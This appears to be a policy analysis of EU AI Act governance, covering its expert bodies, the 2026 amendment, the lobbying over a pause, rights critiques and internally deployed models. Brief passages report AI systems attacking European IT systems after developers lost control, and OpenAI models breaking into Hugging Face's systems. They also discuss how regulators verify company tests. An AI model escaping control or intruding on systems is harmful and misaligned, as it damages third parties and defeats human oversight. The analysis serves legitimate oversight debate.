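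Not everyone thinks disclosing conflicts of interest is enough. Before the Commission appointed the panel, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to the Act's instruction that the AI Office "actively manage" conflicts. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who said that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

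Applied strictly, this principle could exclude many of the people who have seen how frontier companies test their models. The regulation takes a middle course by requiring the Commission to consider conflicts of interest when it chooses the three people for a task. The Commission can then avoid assigning an expert to a case involving a client of the expert's employer. This works for individual tasks but less well for alerts, on which all 60 members vote. If five members withdraw because of a conflict, the alert still needs 31 votes from the remaining 55, so withdrawing has the same effect as voting against the alert and helps the company under scrutiny.

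A conflict of interest can also make an expert too strict. An organisation that earns its income from testing models would gain if the AI Office demanded more outside tests, while one that depends on a company's goodwill for access might prefer to avoid a dispute. Knowing that a member's employer works with AI companies therefore doesn't show whether the member will be stricter or more lenient.

The AI Office is developing a more demanding test for the outside evaluators that model companies hire. It has proposed scoring them on their qualifications and independence, and discussed the proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Evaluators should be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The test covers the evaluator's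 organisation and its finances. Applying a similar test to panel members' employers would close most of the gap, at least for tasks that concern a particular company.

### The Advisory Forum

The Forum is much larger than the panel and openly represents interests. The European Commission chose the Forum's 174 appointed members from more than 700 applications. They serve for two years and can serve a second term. The five permanent members are the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

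According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Act requires the Forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, smaller and larger companies. The Forum meets at least twice a year and publishes an annual report. Its clearest right is that the Commission must consult it when preparing requests for standards and when drafting common specifications. Because the standards bodies sit on the Forum, this consultation brings in practical knowledge but also gives them a say in the requests they will receive.

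Applications closed in September 2025. The Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals complained to the head of the AI Office about the wait. They had asked several times for a timetable and had not received enough information, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. They also argued that without the Forum, discussions took place mainly between the AI Office and the Board. Groups with good contacts in Brussels could still make themselves heard, they said, but those working with the people most affected by AI often could not.

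The dates support the complaint. The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May, less than two weeks before it appointed the Forum. The Forum first met on 19 June, three days after the European Parliament adopted its position on the 2026 amendment. It therefore had no chance to advise on the biggest change to the Act so far while lawmakers were negotiating it. The letter's signatories welcomed the other consultations the Commission held in this period, but they wanted a forum where opposing groups would hear each other's arguments.

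Civil society groups are also unhappy with the Forum's membership. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which coordinated the letter and has a seat itself, counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit. Its *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups focused on rights and the public interest.

That figure is a warning sign, but it does not show that the Commission broke the balance rule. Universities also count as non-commercial, and many may not be registered as non-profits. But trade associations often are, so some of the 36 could represent business. A fair count would sort all 174 members by the interests they represent. Even so, a rights group will probably need allies among the academics to win a vote in the Forum.

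At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Advisory Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one for its commercial members and one for its non-commercial members, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, one of the groups that signed the April letter, represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company, represents the commercial members.

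The AI Office suggested possible subjects for the Forum's advice, and members discussed two that are important to consumers and companies, AI companions and AI agents. The Act provides for opinions at the request of the Commission or the Board, so those two bodies largely decide what the Forum works on. Members who wanted to criticise the postponement of the high-risk rules, for example, would have to raise it within a subject that someone else had chosen, or speak for their own organisations.

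### The AI Board

The Board is probably the most influential of the three bodies, although it has the least scientific expertise. Its members represent the governments whose authorities enforce most of the Act, and the same governments sit in the Council, which can block the Commission's delegated acts. The Commission can lawfully ignore the Board's opinion, but it may then face opposition from those governments later.

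The *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) gave each member state one vote. The Board tried to reach consensus and, if it failed, decided by simple majority. The AI Office had no vote, but it provided the secretariat, drafted the agenda and chaired the sub-groups in which national officials worked through the details. If three member states gave reasons for adding an item to the draft agenda, the Office was supposed to add it, and a majority of member states could force a meeting.

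The Board's chair rotated every six months, which left each holder little time to learn the job. Hungary, Poland and Denmark held it first. The Board was due to settle a permanent method for choosing its chair by January 2026, but governments could not agree on one, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*.

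The Board endorsed new rules for an elected chair with a two-year term at its tenth meeting, which Ireland chaired on 18 November 2026. The next meeting, expected in early March 2027, will be the first under these rules, according to Uuk. A chair who stays for two years can follow a set of guidelines from first draft to final text, and should be better placed to disagree with the Office about the agenda. Governments at the November meeting also compared experiences with market surveillance, prohibited practices and regulatory sandboxes.

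Much of the Board's work is advising the European Commission on documents it is preparing. According to the Commission, the Board discusses guidelines and draft delegated and implementing acts, and has endorsed answers to common questions on how the Act fits with the rules for medical devices. Its standards sub-group has also reported on where national authorities see a need for further standards.

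The AI Board comes closest to taking decisions when it assesses codes of practice. In August 2025 the Board and the Commission confirmed that the Code for general-purpose models was adequate, and in July 2026 they did the same for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. A provider that follows the first code to show compliance is therefore relying partly on the judgement of national governments.

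### Who has a say when the rules change

Lawmakers expected AI to develop faster than they could amend the Act, so they gave the Commission several ways to update the rules. The main one is the delegated act, which changes specified parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. The table shows which bodies the Commission must consult each time and which can only offer advice. The rows on the high-risk list, the compute threshold and the reviews follow the Act's 2024 wording.

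| What changes | How | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum | AI Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses in Annex III | Delegated act (Article 7) | No set role | Can advise if asked | Can advise |
| Compute threshold for systemic risk | Delegated act (Article 51) | Can advise | Can advise if asked | Can advise |
| Requests for technical standards | Commission request to the standards bodies (Article 40) | No set role | Commission must consult it | Commission must consult it |
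| Common specifications | Implementing act (Article 41) | No set role | Commission must consult it | Can advise |
| Guidelines on high-risk classification | Non-binding Commission guidelines (Article 6) | No set role | Can advise if asked | Commission must consult it |
| Codes of practice for models | Outside drafting, then an assessment (Article 56) | Can advise | Can advise if asked | Assesses the code with the Commission |
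| Yearly review of Annex III and the prohibitions, and a wider review every four years | Commission reports to Parliament and the Council (Article 112) | Can advise | Can advise if asked | Commission must take its positions into account |

National governments have the most opportunities to influence a change. If the Commission wants to add a use to Annex III's list of high-risk uses, the Board can give an opinion, the Commission must consult experts named by each member state before adopting the delegated act, and the Council can then object. The Forum has a guaranteed say on standards, but it can advise on the high-risk list only if invited, even though rights groups have most to contribute there.

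The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, and it cannot create a prohibition. The ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images therefore needed a vote in Parliament and the Council. A yearly review can recommend new areas or prohibitions, but Parliament and the Council decide whether to adopt them.

The panel was set up to understand general-purpose models, yet the Act does not require the Commission to consult it before changing the compute threshold for systemic risk. Members can write an opinion on the threshold without being asked, and the secretariat would normally have to publish it, but the Commission has no deadline for responding. If members issue an alert about a particular model that falls below the threshold, however, the AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving the complete file.

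## The case for graduated rules and the case for lighter ones

The 2026 amendment followed a year of argument over how heavy the Act's rules should be. The European Commission and the European Parliament's negotiators had built the Act on duties that rise with risk. Companies, several governments and the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi wanted a pause or lighter rules. Almost everyone accepted that there should be some law. Even the companies that asked for a two-year delay wrote that AI "must, of course, be subject to simplified and practical regulation".

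### Why duties should rise with risk

A spam filter and a tool that ranks job applicants may use similar techniques, but losing an email usually does less harm than losing a job. The Act's recitals therefore call for rules that match "the intensity and scope of the risks". Giving every spam filter the same duties as the ranking tool would waste companies' money on paperwork, and job applicants would have little protection if both had only the spam filter's duties.

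Most of the high-risk duties apply before a sale, because some harms are hard to notice or undo afterwards. For example, an applicant rejected by an AI system sees only the rejection, and without logs and earlier tests nobody may be able to explain it.

The case for one EU law is mainly economic. Without it, a Portuguese firm that wanted to sell its ranker across the EU could face 27 sets of rules, each with its own definitions and tests. A common rulebook should help small firms most, because start-ups cannot afford lawyers in every country as multinationals can.

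Lawmakers also wanted the text to last, so they wrote broad requirements and left the details to standards, codes and guidelines. If researchers develop a better test for bias, the standards bodies can adopt it without a vote in Parliament.

The same reasoning supports the expert bodies. Broad requirements need people who can judge whether a company has met them, and few people in government can do this for the most advanced models.

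When the Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called it "a starting point for a new model of governance built around technology". The other, Brando Benifei, said the AI Office would help companies start complying before the rules applied. The critics' best argument was that much of that help came late.

The Commission kept the design when it proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025. In the explanatory memorandum, it described the changes as technical and as a more efficient way to implement rules that politicians had already agreed. The legislators took a similar view in the recitals of the final text. They accepted that the burden on companies was "heavier than expected", but they blamed late standards and late national authorities, not the requirements themselves.

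### Why companies and governments asked for a pause

The best-known appeal came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst. In an open letter to the Commission, the group asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Nearly 50 chief executives had signed when the letter appeared on 3 July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The list has since grown to almost 60 names, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and Mistral AI.

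Nugent (2025), in *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*, describes a growing movement for a pause, which also included a separate open letter from start-ups and investors in June. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause the same month because common standards were missing. In November, France and Germany asked to delay the high-risk rules by 12 months.

The Commission's position shifted during 2025. In June it said it was open to a pause if compliance tools were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). In July it was not prepared to offer a general grace period, Agence Europe reported. By November it was proposing to postpone the high-risk rules.

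The companies' most persuasive argument was that standards should come before duties. Suppose the firm that makes the ranker has to choose its own measure of fairness, build tests around it and write the documentation because its duties apply before a harmonised standard exists. If a standard published a year later uses a different measure, the firm may have to redo much of that work, which would cost more than waiting for the standard.

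However, the signatories wanted the two years for "further simplification of the new rules" as well as for preparation, and they offered the Commission detailed proposals. A company that only needs a standard can start compliance work once the standard exists, but one that hopes for fewer duties has a reason to delay until the negotiations end.

The companies also complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulation. Among the signatories, this complaint fits Philips better than Airbus or Mercedes-Benz. Philips makes medical devices, so it has to meet the AI Act's requirements alongside the device rules, whereas AI in aircraft and cars falls mainly under transport law. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz still have an interest in the Act's rules on hiring software, for instance, and in the AI requirements from the Act that will be added to transport law.

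A firm that trains an AI system on personal data has to comply with the EU's data protection regulation as well as the AI Act. Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, cited research that the data protection regulation had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones.

A firm must pay for a quality management system whether it sells its ranker to ten employers or ten thousand, so a small firm has to recover the cost from fewer sales. The Commission accepted in its memorandum that the burden falls disproportionately on small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps. But the large companies behind the July letter asked for simplification for start-ups and "large established companies alike".

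Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He expected it to hold back the development and release of advanced models in Europe and to hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

Kaplan had a point about the Code's scope, because the Code calls for independent evaluators and a "healthy risk culture", and Article 55 mentions neither. But the Code is voluntary, so Meta was free to comply with the article in another way.

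Draghi's own case was broader. In his speech on 16 September 2025, he said the United States had produced 40 large foundation models the year before, China 15 and the EU three. He saw a better opening in industry, because European firms hold more than half of the world market for industrial automation, yet only about 10% of the EU's manufacturers used AI. These figures explain his urgency, but they cannot show that the Act caused the gap, because they describe 2024, before any of its duties applied.

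He asked the EU to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks", and to have regulators judge models after release, by what they can do in practice and the risks they have been shown to pose. The second request goes much further, because it would let the ranker's maker sell its tool without a conformity assessment. The authorities would step in if evidence of discrimination emerged.

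Draghi objected to only some of the rules. He said the first prohibitions had taken effect "without major complications", and that the Code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified responsibilities for models. This put him at odds with Meta and with the signatories of the July letter, who had wanted to pause the rules for models too. The signatories had complained that the Code was not ready, and the Commission published it a week later. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs signed both the letter and the Code.

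### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Commission based its proposal on several rounds of consultation. The last general consultation drew 513 responses, and 106 small and medium-sized firms answered a separate survey. Most respondents wanted the digital rules to be simpler to apply. These consultations show only what participants want, and companies with compliance costs have more reason to reply than people who may one day be rejected by an algorithm.

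The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment. It argued that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. This argument is hard to accept for the delay. A shorter postponement and one limited to small firms were obvious alternatives, and each would have affected companies and job applicants differently.

The negotiations were quick. The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament's two lead committees adopted their report five days later, according to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May, and national representatives confirmed it on 13 May, as the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) records. The table compares the Commission's proposal with the adopted law.

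| Subject | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Adopted amendment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support exist, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028 | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Staff's understanding of AI | The Commission and member states encourage companies to act | Companies must take measures themselves |
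| Systems exempt under Article 6(3) | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| Sensitive data for finding bias | Companies may use them where "necessary" | Companies may use them only where "strictly necessary" |
| Marking of AI-generated content by older systems | Six extra months | Four extra months |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | The Commission specifies them later | The law sets them out, including inspections and daily penalties |
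| Overlap with product law | No power to limit duplicate duties | The Commission must limit some of them by delegated act, and machinery moves to Section B |
| Definition of a safety component | No change | Narrower |
| Prohibited practices | No change | Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| Duties for general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 55) | No change | No change |

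The start dates show most clearly how the negotiators changed the plan. The Commission wanted to tie the start of the rules to the readiness of standards. If it had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that enough support existed, the rules for listed uses would have applied from 1 July 2027 and those for products from 1 January 2028. Its guidelines could have counted as support, so the rules might have started while most of the standards were still missing. Companies would have had to prepare without knowing the start date, perhaps with only six months' notice once it was set.

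Parliament and the Council fixed the start dates at the latest ones the Commission had proposed. This gave companies certainty and the longest delay on offer, but it did not establish the principle that duties should wait for standards, because the rules will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist. The Commission's proposal would not have established that principle either, since it had the same final deadlines.

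The July letter partly succeeded. Its signatories asked for a two-year delay and got 16 months for listed uses, 12 months for products and no delay for general-purpose models. Draghi got a postponement of the high-risk stage, but for a fixed period, and the checks before sale remain.

Parliament and the Council also moved the proposal's protections for individuals back towards the 2024 text. They kept the registration of exempt systems and the strict test for using sensitive data. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026) highlighted both points when the deal became public. But Parliament and the Council eased the rules on products more than the Commission had proposed, by narrowing the definition of safety components and changing the treatment of machinery. This was a real gain for manufacturers, who had complained most about overlap.

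National governments, and not only the Parliament, defended some of the protections that survived, although several governments had asked for lighter rules. The Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), a draft of 5 March, had already restored the registration duty in a simplified form and described registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The same draft still treated staff training as something for governments to encourage. By May the duty was back with companies, probably because the Parliament insisted on it.

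### How each side answers the other

Supporters of the Act have good reasons not to wait for standards before applying it. A firm can test its ranker for bias without a harmonised standard. Waiting would also let the people who write the standards control when the law started, and some of the companies that take part in that work would benefit from delay.

The critics can answer by citing the final text's recitals, where the legislators accepted that missing standards could raise costs significantly and that timely support reduces the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across member states. That risk weakens the case for a single law. If a German authority and a Spanish one each decide for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy means, a firm can face two different tests under the same article.

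The two sides also disagree about what product law already covers. The legislators argued that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on a model, and that it complements product laws without duplicating them. Manufacturers can reply that the legislators ordered the Commission to find and limit overlapping duties, which would make little sense if there were none. Both can be right, because the laws may impose different requirements but still make manufacturers repeat similar paperwork and audits.

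Draghi's proposal to pause until the drawbacks are clearer has a practical weakness, because nobody can learn much about the drawbacks of rules that nobody applies. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* criticizes the Act but also objects to a pause, since a delay would leave rigid rules unchanged. It argues that the EU should instead build in ways to track the law's good and bad effects and revise it in response. The Act already provides for yearly reviews and delegated acts, but these mostly adjust lists and thresholds. Supporters of a pause could answer that supervised test environments would produce some of the missing evidence before the duties bind everyone.

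Judging systems after release would work best where harm is visible and someone has an interest in reporting it. A hospital would notice a surgical robot that cuts in the wrong place, though perhaps too late to protect the patient. The approach would work much less well for the ranker, because rejected applicants do not know how the tool treated others. Judging the ranker after release would at least require logs and test results, and the duty to keep those is part of what the critics want to lighten. The critics' best answer is that documents prepared in advance can also fail to reveal the bias, and that regulators should spend their time on systems that show signs of trouble.

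On models, the Commission can point to Draghi's remark that the Code had clarified responsibilities, and to the large American developers that signed it. But their signatures do not show that the rules impose little burden. A company may sign because it expects easier treatment from the AI Office, and still release a model later in Europe than elsewhere, or without some of its features.

### The factual claims behind the dispute

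Much of this disagreement depends on claims that evidence could support or undermine:

- The high-risk category mostly covers systems that can do serious harm, at a cost that even small firms can bear. The Commission's case needs this to be true, while the critics think the category is too broad or too expensive.
- Existing product and data laws already deal with most of the risks. If so, the AI Act adds mainly paperwork for many manufacturers.
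- Training compute identifies the models that pose systemic risk. Duties for models rise with risk only if it does.
- Standards bodies and code drafters can produce usable rules in time, and revise them as the technology changes, without letting the companies write their own obligations.
- Rules on models lead developers to delay or withhold releases in Europe.
- Regulators have the staff, access and expertise to check what companies report before release, or to detect harm soon enough afterwards.

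## The case for stronger rights protection and the case for stricter model oversight

Stan (2026) reported in July, in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, that industry found the EU's simplification of its digital rules too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Many of those groups already considered the AI Act too weak in 2024. They want better protection for people judged by AI systems, such as job applicants and asylum seekers. A second camp also thinks the Act requires too little, but is mainly concerned with the few companies that build the most capable models.

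### Why a safety test fits rights badly

A lift maker can count how often its doors fail in 100,000 trials and decide whether the number is low enough. The maker of a tool that ranks job applicants has to reason about discrimination in a similar way, reducing the risk until what remains is acceptable. But the right to equal treatment belongs to each person. If the tool marks down an applicant because of her disability, its fair treatment of almost everyone else does not help her.

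*It's complicated* (2025), a study of the Act's non-discrimination provisions, finds that most of them focus on providers from a product-safety perspective. It criticises the Act for not consistently covering direct, indirect and intersectional discrimination in a system's input data and outputs. The ranker would discriminate directly if it deducted points for being a woman, and indirectly if it deducted them for career breaks. The discrimination would be intersectional if women and ethnic minorities each got fair scores on average but women from ethnic minorities did not. The Act's most explicit duties on bias concern data, so a firm could examine its data carefully and still miss this pattern in the scores. The Act's general duty to manage risks also covers the scores, but does not specify which patterns to look for.

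The campaign group Access Now objects to the risk-based design itself, which it says in *What's not in the EU AI Act deal* "narrowed human rights protections to a limited number of use cases". For example, software that picks tenants for a private landlord is not on the high-risk list unless it scores their creditworthiness, though losing a home can be as serious as losing a job.

Defenders of the Act can reply that other laws still apply to the landlord. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists three EU equality directives that protect people whether or not a system is high-risk, and the one on race also covers housing. But a rejected tenant needs evidence to bring a claim under these laws, and the AI Act requires logs and documentation only for high-risk systems.

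### Providers who assess themselves

A provider decides whether its system is high-risk and whether an exemption applies. In seven of the eight listed areas, it also decides whether the system meets the requirements. These self-assessments protect people only if providers can recognise a risk to someone's rights.

Before the duties applied, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) carried out 38 interviews with suppliers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment*. The interviews covered sensitive areas such as asylum, education, employment and law enforcement. FRA (2025) concluded that many people in the field do not know how to assess or reduce these risks systematically.

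There were too few interviews to establish how common the problem is, and some companies may have learned more since. But even an honest provider cannot reliably judge whether its system is exempt if it does not recognise rights risks.

FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) also warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes. Vague terms let a provider argue that its product falls outside the rules. According to PONT Data&Privacy's summary, *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, FRA proposes interpreting "AI system" and "high-risk" broadly. The Commission's draft guidelines mostly do this for the listed uses, but lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component for products in 2026.

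Civil society groups had more success with the public register. In February 2026, more than 50 organisations and experts urged lawmakers to keep the registration of exempt systems, as CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* reported. Parliament and the Council kept it but required fewer details to be registered.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, published the open letter *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026) on 15 April. The signatories welcomed the register but argued that its omissions, including the provider's reasons for claiming an exemption, "complicate, rather than simplify, effective oversight". The final law left these details out. The signatories' argument was good because providers must write down their reasons anyway and would save little by not publishing a summary.

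### Police, borders and remedies

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which campaigns on surveillance and migration, said in a statement published by EDRi that the Act creates a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities. The coalition considers this perhaps the most harmful part of the Act. The Act does not cover national security, and police, migration and border systems are registered in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. AI in the EU's large migration databases, such as Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, does not have to comply until 2030, according to the copy of the statement from EuroMed Rights. The coalition also objected that European companies may still export systems that the Act bans in the EU.

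Caterina Rodelli of Access Now told Computer Weekly that the second standard would first affect "the most marginalised in society", meaning migrants and racialised people. They are also among the people least able to challenge a decision. Governments can reply that publishing details of an investigative tool would help suspects avoid it. That is a reasonable argument for a closed register, but not for giving a migration database until 2030 to comply.

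People harmed by an AI system also have limited remedies. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) points out that the Act does not guarantee them compensation, and describes the Product Liability Directive as covering only material harms, such as death and property damage. Data protection law provides compensation only when the harm comes from processing personal data. That could help a rejected job applicant, since a CV is personal data, but she would still have to prove that the employer or the maker of the CV-ranking system broke the law. The Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that might have made such claims easier.

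Lawmakers met some of the demands. The final Act includes a right to an explanation, a right to complain and a fundamental rights impact assessment, none of which were in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but has no power under the Act to award damages. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, although a job applicant may not count as a consumer.

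Scholars disagree about who must carry out the impact assessment. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as mandatory for most deployers of high-risk systems, while *It's complicated* says private parties do not need one. Both claims are too broad, because the duty covers some private firms, such as lenders, but not most private employers.

The ADAPT Centre's researchers value the assessment because it should cover every right that a system may affect, whereas earlier methods examined only one right or a related group. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes it as a useful model with a narrow scope. The paper recommends updating assessments after any major change and giving regulators, worker representatives and affected communities enough information to test whether the safeguards work. It is not yet clear how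 much weight the authorities will give an assessment when they enforce the Act.

These additions did not satisfy the groups that had campaigned for them. After three years of joint campaigning, AlgorithmWatch concluded in *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (Aszódi, 2024) that the Act had missed opportunities on privacy, equality and the presumption of innocence.

### The November 2026 open letter

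Supporters of stricter model oversight point to the scale of possible harm. A biased system for ranking job applicants harms people who apply to the employers that use it, and an authority can order its maker to fix it. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws could damage hospitals and power companies in many countries within days. Supporters therefore argue that the strictest checks should apply to the few companies that build such models, and should take place before anything goes wrong.

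The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy and safety, made this case in a November 2026 open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. According to Uuk, they were joined by two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

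The signatories argued that systemic risk had changed sharply during the year. The latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities, and AI systems had attacked European IT systems after their developers lost control of them. They asked EU leaders for three things:

1. **Full enforcement of the Act and the Code of Practice.** The AI Office should follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.
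2. **The capacity to verify what companies declare.** The signatories gave compute use and evaluation results as examples.
3. **Support for a Technology Stability Board for AI.** This would be an international body, as proposed by Canada.

They also argued that these measures would benefit European companies.

The second demand matters most. A company calculates for itself whether its training run passed 10²⁵ FLOP and chooses how hard to push its model in a test. A weak attempt to make the model do harm may find nothing. If the AI Office cannot check the calculation or the testing, it may not know when to use its stronger powers. The first two demands require money, staff and the political will to confront large American developers, but no new duties for companies.

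In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) doubts that access would be enough. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For instance, if two companies both reported that a model had passed its tests, readers could see that one had stopped testing much earlier. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

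### Models that never leave the company

The strictest duties may not apply to some of the most capable models. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) uses the term "internal deployment" for cases where only a model's developer can use it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

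Researchers worry most about internal models being used for AI research, because a flawed model could help build its successor before any outsider had examined it. Internal models can also harm outsiders directly. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and that a research model available only inside OpenAI had the broadest confirmed role.

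The legal dispute begins with Article 2, which applies the Act to AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing them on the market, so a company can argue that a model it never sells is outside the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this argument because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

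Pistillo's best counterargument has three steps. First, a model usually needs software and tools around it to do useful work, such as writing code or running experiments, and these make it part of an AI system. Second, the company puts that system into service when staff in the EU start using it. Third, under Recital 97, a model that its provider has built into its own system counts as placed on the market once the system is in service, so the duties for models apply.

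The law firm Weil relies on the same recital but starts from the opposite default. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* advises that the Act generally does not cover a model used only internally, as long as no product or service depends on it and it does not affect anyone's rights. These conditions bring the two readings closer together. A model that writes much of the code in a company's commercial products looks essential to them, so the Act might cover it even on Weil's reading. A model that only runs experiments for a future model is harder to classify.

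The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This position works for a model that eventually reaches the market and for its internal versions, which the Commission counts as the same model. It helps less if the company never releases anything from that run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that opinion is divided on how the AI Office can use its powers before a company releases a model, because the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market.

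The table shows where this leaves four typical cases.

| How the company uses the model | Do the duties for models apply? |
|---|---|
| It uses an internal version of a model it has already released | Yes, on the Commission's view that both are the same model |
| It is still testing a model that it plans to release | Yes, according to the Commission, but Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market |
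| Its staff use the model to develop products, and it never releases the model | Disputed. Pistillo would generally include it if staff use it in the EU. Weil would include it only if it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights |
| It developed the model solely for scientific research and uses it for nothing else | No, under Article 2(6) |

The last exclusion is probably narrow. Pistillo contrasts research into how neural networks work, which might qualify, with work on making a company's chips run more efficiently, which serves its products. Pistillo still concludes that internal deployment "remains an open question". California's SB 53 avoids this problem by explicitly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

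The AI Office's strongest measures also poorly suit these models, since it cannot recall a model that was never on the EU market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they can require, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem. Such an order could work for an internal model, but only if the Act applies to it. Incident reports have the same weakness. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that companies had to report the Hugging Face incident but may not have to report future ones.

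### What defenders of the Act reply

One reply to both camps is that companies need to know in advance which rules apply to them. A list of uses is more predictable than a duty that covers every AI system affecting someone's rights. But the Act is not very predictable now. FRA found that people in the field struggle to assess rights risks, and lawyers disagree about how the Act applies to internal models. An amendment that copied California's approach would make the law stricter and clearer.

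The Commission could also argue that it already has enough power over models, since it can run its own evaluations and designate models that companies have not notified. A spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place". Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, agreed about the legal powers but told Soares that the AI Office needed political backing, resources and expertise to use them. The letter's signatories mostly agree with Benifei. The first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, could open in December, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

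The objection about staff shortages is harder to answer. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Outside checks on every high-risk system would need far more assessors than Europe has. This is a good reason to phase in such checks, perhaps starting with hiring and policing, but it does little to justify accepting companies' declarations indefinitely.

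Trade secrets matter more for some proposals than for others. A public summary of why a CV tool is exempt would reveal little to a competitor. The full results of a cyberattack test could help both competitors and criminals, so inspectors need a secure way to read them.

The Act's defenders can also point out that lawmakers have closed a large gap before. In Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute recalls warning in August 2021 that the draft did not address general-purpose AI. That November, the Council's Slovenian presidency suggested that such AI might need separate treatment, and the final Act included a chapter on it.

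### Where the two cases conflict

Both camps distrust self-assessment, and some campaigners make both cases. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition launched in August, asks the EU to strengthen data protection and lead efforts towards a temporary pause on dangerous AI systems until their makers can prove to independent evaluators that they are safe.

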